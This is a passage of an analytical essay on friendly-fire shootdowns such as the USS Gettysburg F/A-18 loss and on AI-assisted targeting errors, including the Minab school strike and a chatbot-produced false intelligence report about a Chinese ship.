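
For each track, the software, the operators or both first decide which replies and messages belong to it, and then label it, for example as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. If they attach a valid encrypted reply to the wrong track, they may treat that object as friendly and fail to recognize the aircraft that sent the reply as friendly.

The label doesn't show most of the evidence behind it. "Unknown" could mean that the ship questioned the aircraft and got no reply, that a reply arrived but the software never linked it to the aircraft, or that nobody has looked yet. Depending on the reason, the crew might need to repeat the question, check the equipment or call the aircraft by radio, but the symbol doesn't show them which.

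A crew's response to an unknown contact depends on its orders. Eyer writes that during an attack like the one on Gettysburg's group, ships have to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under such an order, a failure in IFF or a data link can expose a friendly aircraft to fire. The opposite order, to fire only at contacts positively identified as hostile, would protect friendly aircraft better but let more missiles through.

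### How Gettysburg lost touch with its group

Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which deployed in September 2024. Its job was to coordinate the group's defence against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. The Navy released its investigation of the shootdown on 4 December 2025, with many parts blacked out. According to Air Force Times, the 152-page report traced the shootdown to rushed training, failing equipment and mistakes on the night.

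The cruiser Gettysburg had little practice working with the rest of the group. The Navy had planned a ten-day group exercise but cut it to two days because of a shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It returned to the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before it fired on the fighters.

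Gettysburg's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators as finding that Link 16 had "noticeably degraded" and dropped out many times in the days and hours before the shots. Several crew members reported frequent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies didn't appear, and IFF data didn't match the tracks from CEC. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the core system that lets Gettysburg work with other units, including in how it identified contacts and shared tracks.

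These faults were more dangerous in one respect because they were intermittent. Crews know to find other evidence when an IFF display is dead, but if it usually works, they have reason to trust it again each time it recovers. Air Force Times reports that the strike group had left the IFF problems essentially unaddressed.

### The night of 21 December

The investigation gives times in GMT, three hours behind local time. At about 5 p.m. on 21 December, the group launched planned strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg had not helped plan them. The air wing's briefing on air defence had not gone to every unit involved, and the cruiser's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. The Aviationist quotes the report as saying that watch team members in the combat information centre did not understand the timing, the plan for the aircraft's return or the likely Houthi response.

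Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Commanders then reassigned some strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he called his superiors to raise concerns.

Later that night, the defending fighters received orders to return to the carrier. At about the same time, a new watch team took over in the cruiser's combat information centre. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. The E-2D overhead was also having trouble with its radar. The cruiser's IFF system was faulty again, and the new watch team didn't know.

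Some people on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. When the fighters appeared on their screens as unknown, the watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles.

The first target was an F/A-18F Super Hornet that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew at first thought the missile was chasing a drone. When the missile turned toward them, they ejected just before it hit, and both survived. A second Super Hornet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile launch and turn toward them. The pilot accelerated using the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Gettysburg also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it.

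The different kinds of evidence had failed in different ways:

| Evidence | How it could have identified the fighters | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar | An unbroken track could have kept an earlier friendly label | Reduced coverage during the helicopter landing |
| IFF | An encrypted reply should have blocked the launch | Intermittent faults that the watch team didn't know about |
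| Link 16 | The fighters' own reports of position and identity | Repeated dropouts and a problem with the position messages |
| E-2D | A separate radar view from above | Radar trouble |
| Return plan | Expected times and routes | The watch team didn't understand the plan |
| Voice radio | Warnings from people who knew | Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored |

Many of these failures had related causes. If they had been independent, such a combination would have been very unlikely. The months apart left the crew unfamiliar with the group's plans and habits, and because of the watch change, some people on the ship may have known about a fault that their replacements did not. The returning fighters also came close to the ship during the helicopter landing.

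### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that operators had labelled an anti-ship cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the group's battle watch captain, who supervises the fighting for the admiral, did not order Gettysburg to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement.

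Those five minutes matter less than they seem to, because Gettysburg launched both missiles in about the first minute. A later order could have protected the third fighter but couldn't have prevented either launch. An immediate order might have stopped the second missile, which the cruiser fired after the first had exploded.

Eyer explains that the strike group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts unless the admiral or the battle watch captain objects. In automation terms, the group's staff were on the loop, but they were supervising a ship instead of a machine. Eyer also says that at least one person on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to be heard over the noise.

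### Evidence that may have been stuck in one program

Eyer wrote his account before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story. It explains more of the technical sequence than the public reports do, but those reports don't confirm all of it.

In his version, at least one operator on Gettysburg did receive a correct Mode 5 reply from the fighter. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When full coverage returned, the radar detected the fighter again, and the crew labelled it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the aircraft from its radar signals and reported this by push-button instead of by voice, but the report got stuck in the computer. CEC was also out of order.

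Eyer also claims that the ship's Command and Decision program, the part of Aegis that handles IFF data, had three faults that nobody had told the crew about. It sometimes delayed Link 16 position messages, electronic warfare reports and Mode 5 replies. If this is right, three apparently separate ways of recognising a friendly aircraft depended on the same unreliable software.

That would make the program a common cause of failure, and improving the three sources would hardly help. But Eyer doesn't claim that the program always lost all three kinds of message together, so having three sources may still have given the crew some protection.

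It is unclear whether part of the problem was with the aircraft. Eyer had heard that the fighter was not transmitting on Link 16 when Gettysburg fired, but the investigation, as TWZ quotes it, lists a problem with Link 16 position messages among the cruiser's deficiencies.

### Was the captain's decision wrong?

The Navy concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the commanding officer, Hodges. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes the report as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators found that Hodges had low situation awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They also said earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

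There are good reasons to accept this finding. The faulty equipment explains why the fighters appeared as unknown, but not why the crew decided they were missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the investigation listed "multiple data points" showing that the aircraft were friendly. The IFF and Link 16 problems had gone on for weeks, and investigators concluded that Hodges could have understood and reduced the risks they created. A captain who knew that IFF replies often failed to appear had reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, and could have made sure each new watch team knew about the problem.

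A naval officer who briefed reporters on the investigation said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea by then, and this is the only US fighter they are known to have shot down there. The fault alone was therefore probably not enough to cause a shootdown, though other ships may have had better training, quieter nights or more luck.

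But "available to the commanding officer" can mean either information that existed somewhere on the ship or information that Hodges could find and understand in the time he had. The first standard is much harsher. Hodges also had some reason to expect that the automatic IFF check would stop him from firing at a friendly aircraft, and the watch team believed the system was working. Breaking Defense reports that investigators criticised crew members for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This looks like the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described, but a crew can't correct for a fault that nobody has told them about.

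The public explanation gives the equipment too little weight. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means speaking up persistently when a commander is about to make a mistake. The summary doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, but then describes the IFF and radar malfunctions.

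The shootdown would almost certainly not have happened if IFF had worked, assuming the launch block functions as Eyer describes. It probably also would not have happened if the watch team had known the return plan and questioned the missile label. The finding against Hodges is therefore a reasonable judgment of his decision, but it does not adequately explain the accident. Some senior officers seem to have agreed. In his endorsement of the report, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group.

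Hodges left his command in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the public report doesn't show whether the Navy fired him. The Navy said it had held people accountable but did not publish names or punishments. The aircrew had been upset for months that nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat. One pilot's account of the ejection ended up on social media.

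### What the Navy repaired

Officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct deficiencies in the Aegis system. That is about the price of the lost fighter, which Business Insider put at roughly $60 million. The work includes correcting the IFF problem, which turned out to affect the whole surface fleet. The Navy also started 15 initiatives in combat training, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center.

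These repairs address both halves of the accident, but neither number measures how well they worked. It would be more useful to know what share of friendly aircraft ships now label correctly during exercises, and how quickly a watch team notices when IFF stops working. In December 2025, an official said the Navy was still "on a path" to clearing its backlog of software faults. A senior official also told Breaking Defense he couldn't say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

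Better training could help even with faults that nobody has found yet. Crews that train only on working equipment learn to expect it to work. Practising with IFF switched off without warning would show them what the failure looks like on their own displays.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Gettysburg's crew wrongly decided that an unknown contact was a missile, but in the first Patriot friendly-fire loss of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system's computer misidentified the aircraft. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery.

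A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The Tornado's descent toward its airfield met these criteria. They would have been much tighter if they had covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have, and the board considered their breadth a contributory factor.

The Patriot crew had few ways to check the classification. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. The battery did not have the codes loaded for one of the two IFF modes in use, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but the board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the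 track as the Tornado's path changed.

The battery was also badly isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It lacked the wider air picture, which might have shown a group of friendly aircraft coming home. Gettysburg had far better communications and was supposed to coordinate the defence of the whole group, but its crew still knew too little about where the group's aircraft were.

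On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the fighter as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's task force later found that the Patriot's IFF equipment had performed poorly in the war, as it had in earlier training exercises, and that air defence units lacked a good shared picture of the sky. More than 20 years later, Gettysburg had similar trouble with both, though with different equipment.

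In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the aircraft were flying home toward the forces that shot at them. Their approach resembled an attack, and the lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm it. A classifier that uses only flight profile will have this problem at any busy base or carrier, so a contact on a normal return route that does not reply to IFF deserves another check before anyone fires, if there is time.

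### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, two days into the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters were shot down by mistake over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had hit the jets during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), the Wall Street Journal then reported that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them. The Journal relied on three people familiar with early findings, and Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

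The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since "air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. But they could point to different failures. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) reports that, according to the Journal's sources, Kuwaiti forces declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, the pilot may have relied on someone else's identification. If the pilot identified the aircraft alone, the main questions would be about the fighter's own equipment and what the pilot could see.

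Kuwaiti forces also had a recent reason to fear missing an attack. About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that radar did not detect the drone and that the soldiers had received an all-clear about 20 minutes before it hit. After an undetected attack like that, people may reasonably become willing to fire on less evidence.

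Neither government appears to have published an investigation of the F-15E losses. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counted the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, but that public information still did not fully explain the mistaken identification. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether IFF failed, whether the two countries' forces shared a data link, or whether the Kuwaitis knew the fighters' route.

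## Choosing targets with linked databases, targeting software and language models

The Gettysburg and Patriot crews had about a minute to identify an approaching aircraft, but a targeting cell can misidentify a building even after studying it for years. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US records listed the school as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Several people had reviewed the target before the launch, but most were probably working from the same outdated description.

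### From a database entry to an approved target

A deliberate target is one that planners choose in advance, usually a fixed site such as a base or a bridge. In the US military, it begins as an entry in a database called MIDB, which describes the site and gives its location. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input.

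Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, keeps its own target list, compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers, according to former military leaders interviewed by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Press accounts and interviews suggest roughly this sequence for a deliberate target, although the order can vary:

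| Step | What the person mainly reads | Could it reveal that a base has become a school? |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Location and type of site, entered by an analyst | Only if somebody has updated it |
| Imagery check | Satellite pictures | Yes, if they are recent and the analyst compares them with older ones |
| Vetting (optional) | The intelligence behind the entry | Yes, because this step tests whether the entry is accurate |
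| Ranking in Maven | A symbol on a map, a priority and suggested weapons | Only if the operator or the software consults other sources |
| Legal review | The target file and an estimate of civilian harm | Rarely, if the file describes a base |
| Commander's decision | A summary of the target and the options for striking it | Rarely |
| Last review, 24 to 48 hours before | The target record and perhaps new pictures | Yes, if the reviewer looks for changes |

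People see the original evidence during the imagery check, vetting and possibly the last review. At other stages, they mostly read someone's description of it. According to War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser assess whether a strike could comply with international law and a policy adviser assess whether it should go ahead. Both need to know what the building is before they start. If someone has recorded a school as a naval base, a careful legal analysis that relies on that record will not protect the children inside.

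Vetting could catch this kind of error, but US doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. As another check, Albergotti writes, reviewers who notice an anomaly would normally ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software is well suited to finding changes that people overlook, but reviewers use it only after someone has noticed something.

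### What the language model does in Maven

Press accounts agree that Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the first strikes on Iran, but they differ on what it was used for. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, and The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

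That last number matches the number of targets US forces reportedly struck, so the targets the model suggested may have been confused with those the whole campaign hit. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. If that is right, many of the 1,000 targets probably came from existing lists.

These jobs carry different safety risks. A summary can leave out the one sentence that casts doubt on a target. A ranking determines what people look at first, and War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap" in which software filters the options a commander sees. A drafted legal justification may be the most problematic, since it can read like independent legal work while depending on the same database entry as the other outputs. If that entry is wrong, a lawyer won't discover the error by correcting the draft's reasoning.

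On 11 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's possible role in the school strike to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the Minab strike. Most of what outsiders know about the planning comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

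The school stood on land that had once been inside an IRGC compound. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, according to which a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The remaining naval installation was less than 100 yards away. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation published in September, reports that the school had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above.

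In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several more times, but no one updated its entry. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the GAO had already reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

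The New York Times reported that planners used seven-year-old images. Such images would date from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up and around the time the analyst noticed the changes. They probably showed the wall, so their age doesn't fully explain the mistake. But a wall beside a military base doesn't look strange by itself. A reviewer would have had to compare the images with older ones or ask what the building was for.

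Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who develop targets), lawyers and commanders reviewed the Minab site, and confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout.

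Central Command also had a team whose job was to look for risks to civilians. The Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and it did not review the Minab site before the strike, The New Indian Express reports. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) summarises a July CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but it was relaying an American report. If the warnings covered Minab, it is harder to argue that the reviewers had no reason to doubt the entry. Both accounts could still be true, because in a database full of old entries the same warning may appear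 on hundreds of targets, and people in a hurry may stop treating it as a reason to doubt any particular one.

### The strike and the official response

The provincial governor said the strike took place at about 10:45 a.m. local time, roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A satellite image taken about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that later images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, which suggests an attack on a group of buildings rather than on the school alone.

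Counts of the dead vary:

| Who made the count | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Drop Site News, an investigative outlet, from its own reporting | At least 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | – |
| Iranian authorities | 168 | 123, aged 7 to 12 |

The Drop Site figures, which also include 26 teachers, come from WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN figure, and Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) gives the Iranian figure. Some reports in March put the total at 175 or more.

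US officials have said very little on the record. In March, President Trump suggested that another country could have fired the missile. Experts who examined images for The New York Times and CNN said that fragments shown on Iranian state media were consistent with a Tomahawk (TIME, 2026). By then, according to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public (2026), a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command.

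Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that in June Trump said of the strike, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." In October, a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing new to announce. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed officials who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months and that advisers to Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

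Other bodies have acted without the Pentagon's report. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, the mission cited a failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. The mission's finding isn't binding, and it doesn't depend on whether software contributed. In November, Iran said it had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

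### The case that people failed and software would have helped

People made the original mistake and left it in the database through years of peacetime, when they had time to correct it. The information they needed was easy to find. The school had a website, and Albergotti reports that it also turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings. Software can check such sources for thousands of sites, which people would find tedious. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services like Google Maps could pick out anomalies for people to examine.

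Such a check looks practical. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and a program flags 9 of them along with 10 percent of the 990 valid targets. That makes 108 flagged targets, 99 of them valid. If a person needs 15 minutes to resolve each one, the work takes 27 hours. A team of ten could finish it in a morning, but one person would need more than three eight-hour days, about as long as Central Command reportedly had to approve all the targets.

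Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than its supporters suggest. Albergotti says AI would be unlikely to make the mistake, but doesn't describe any test of AI on such a task. Maven was already in use and, as far as is known, did not flag the target. Palantir responds that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That defence is reasonable if nobody had asked for the software to check the data, but in that case Maven's performance can't show how well such a check would work. Targeting systems also usually run on classified networks separate from the public internet, so even a simple web search requires some setup.

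Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, blames commanders and neglect. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, he could barely find people to fill the posts. If he is right, the armed forces turned to faster software partly because they had too few of the experts who would have questioned its output.

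### The case that speed and scale removed the check

Maven let a small staff process far more targets, but it did not add people who could tell whether a target was real. If 1 percent of a target list is wrong, a staff that can prepare 100 strikes on the first day will include one error on average, and a staff that can prepare 1,000 will include ten. The slower staff would also presumably start with the targets that mattered most and that it knew best, which might not have included a former building on the edge of a provincial naval base.

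*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (*Opinio Juris*, 2026) makes a version of this argument, claiming that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. The reported expectation that Maven would notice old intelligence fits this claim well. Such complacency could have led each reviewer to check less than they would have with paper files.

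War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target. Most of the review happened before the first day, and many people worked at once. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day for four days would have had almost 58 minutes of labour per target, or about 12 minutes for each of five reviews, which would be enough time to look for a school online.

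The failure therefore depended both on time and on whether anyone had the task of looking for evidence that a target was civilian. On the same assumptions, a civilian-harm team of ten would have had 29 minutes per target, while the one person left had less than three. In practice, that person could have examined only a small sample of the targets.

A slower campaign might still have reached the same compound a week later, with the same entry in the database. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to check. The administration, not the software, set the pace by ordering a huge opening assault, which Maven made easier to carry out. Military officials also differ on how to use the time that software saves. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI some military leaders urge caution* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who wanted AI to help troops identify targets and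 strike them faster, while officials at US Special Operations Command described it as a way to give troops more time to focus.

The outdated entry is the better established of the two causes because several news organisations have reported it since March, though their sources may overlap. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven rests mainly on the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The two explanations are compatible. The old entry put the school on the list, and the rush and the missing reviewers made it less likely that anyone would remove it. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more without knowing whether Central Command vetted this target, which The Decoder reports is still unclear. If Central Command did vet it and the vetting failed, more time might not have helped.

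What Maven did with the entry is also disputed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, since every account describes human approval, but he did not say what evidence that person saw.

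### Why more supporting evidence may not help

Software that gathers everything related to a target can make a wrong database entry look better supported. A search for an IRGC naval facility in Minab could return a thousand items, such as old reports, intercepted messages and pictures of patrol boats. Many would accurately describe the base next to the building, and others might repeat the database entry. The search would find almost all of them whether the building was a barracks or a school, so they are hardly any evidence of which it is.

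Evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent sure that the building is military rather than a school, which is odds of 19 to 1. The reviewer then notices a playground in one picture. If 60 in 100 schools have a playground, compared with 1 in 100 military buildings, a school is 60 times as likely to have one. That picture should outweigh the other thousand items, because it changes the odds to 19 to 60 and lowers the chance that the building is military to 24 percent.

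A program that counts supporting items, or a language model asked to summarise the case for a strike, may mention the playground only deep in its report or leave it out. One remedy is to have a second program look for the case against the strike. War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continually tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. For a target like Minab, the red team would also have to check basic facts, for instance by searching for signs that civilians use the building.

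### What changed after the strike

The reported changes are mostly to the software. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir built new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) describes them as upgrades that make the system review its underlying intelligence before it recommends anything. In October, Central Command also held a symposium at its Tampa headquarters on reducing civilian harm, with technical experts and some foreign allies.

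The new tools address the right problem, but how much they help will depend on which data they can access. A program that searches only the main database would still miss a note like the one from 2019. It would also need access to the unconnected tools, recent images and preferably public sources. Staff who already expected Maven to find bad intelligence may now feel justified in leaving that job to it.

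A useful test would be to add some known former military sites to a practice target list and count how many the software and the staff catch, separately and together. Central Command could also change its reviews, for example by requiring vetting for every deliberate target or refusing to approve strikes based on images more than a few months old. Either rule would slow planning, but strikes on fixed buildings can usually be delayed.

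### A false report about a Chinese ship

A few weeks or months after Minab, where software reportedly passed on a human mistake, an analyst passed on a mistake made by software. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

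Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes an analyst for a special operations command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Commanders accepted it and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

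The second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first, because once the chatbot's answer had the format of an official report, readers had no obvious way to tell that a machine had produced the central claim. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report looked like any other. A label showing which statements came from a model, with links to the original documents, would have let the first commander who read the report check the claim, as officials did much later.

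Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources.

Important details of the incident are unknown. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* reports that the Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to requests for comment. It is also unclear whether the model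 invented the nuclear components or misread an ambiguous entry, such as one for equipment with both civilian and military uses. Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias, but it may have been plain carelessness, because outsiders don't know whether the analyst had evidence against the chatbot's answer.

One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would have caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but war would have required China to respond with force and both sides to escalate. The claim that similar errors had happened before is more worrying. People familiar with the military's AI programs also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common way to verify what the tools produce. The public learned of this error because officials caught it and someone told CNN, so nobody can tell from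 the known cases how many false reports have gone unnoticed.

Intelligence staff have used such tools for some time. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reports that Marines of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used generative AI on an earlier Pacific deployment to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats. The ship incident shows that only a few steps can separate this work from the firing of a weapon, though it seems safer than choosing targets because nobody fires as a direct result.

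### Did civilian deaths rise when Maven arrived?

Advocates of AI targeting often argue that it will reduce civilian harm by making strikes more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines whether this happened in Somalia, where the U.S. military introduced Maven in December 2017. Its title includes the claim that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", but its summary contains only the weaker claim that there is no evidence AI reduced harm. The Intercept published a version under the stronger headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

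Shabibi acknowledges that the data are limited because the number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified. Outside researchers can therefore compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, but not strikes that used it with strikes that didn't.

A before-and-after comparison is less convincing because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and the air campaign then intensified. If 20 strikes killed 4 civilians in one year and 40 strikes killed 8 in the next, deaths would double but the number of deaths per strike would stay the same. Even a rise in deaths per strike could come from looser rules or different kinds of targets, and better reporting from the area could also make deaths appear to increase.

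Maven's early effect on strikes in Somalia is also doubtful, because analysts there reportedly soon stopped using its flickering marks. The early software may not have increased or reduced civilian deaths by much.

The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused deaths. Advocates likewise can't show that the software protected civilians in Somalia, though the analysis puts some pressure on them to provide evidence. The military has records that could support their case but hasn't released them. A fair test would compare similar strikes from the same months, with and without Maven, and count civilian deaths the same way for both.

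Shabibi also describes one strike in which Maven's contribution is easier to trace. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was to treat it as a threat. Better detection software would not necessarily have improved that judgment.

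## How displays and controls lead operators into error

The people who reviewed the Minab target worked from an incorrect database entry. Operators can also make fatal mistakes when every sensor is working and the right number is on a screen in front of them. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes reported that an airliner was descending toward them while their own consoles showed it climbing. Accidents like this have several causes, often including how a screen presents information or how a control works.

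### Common faults in screens and controls

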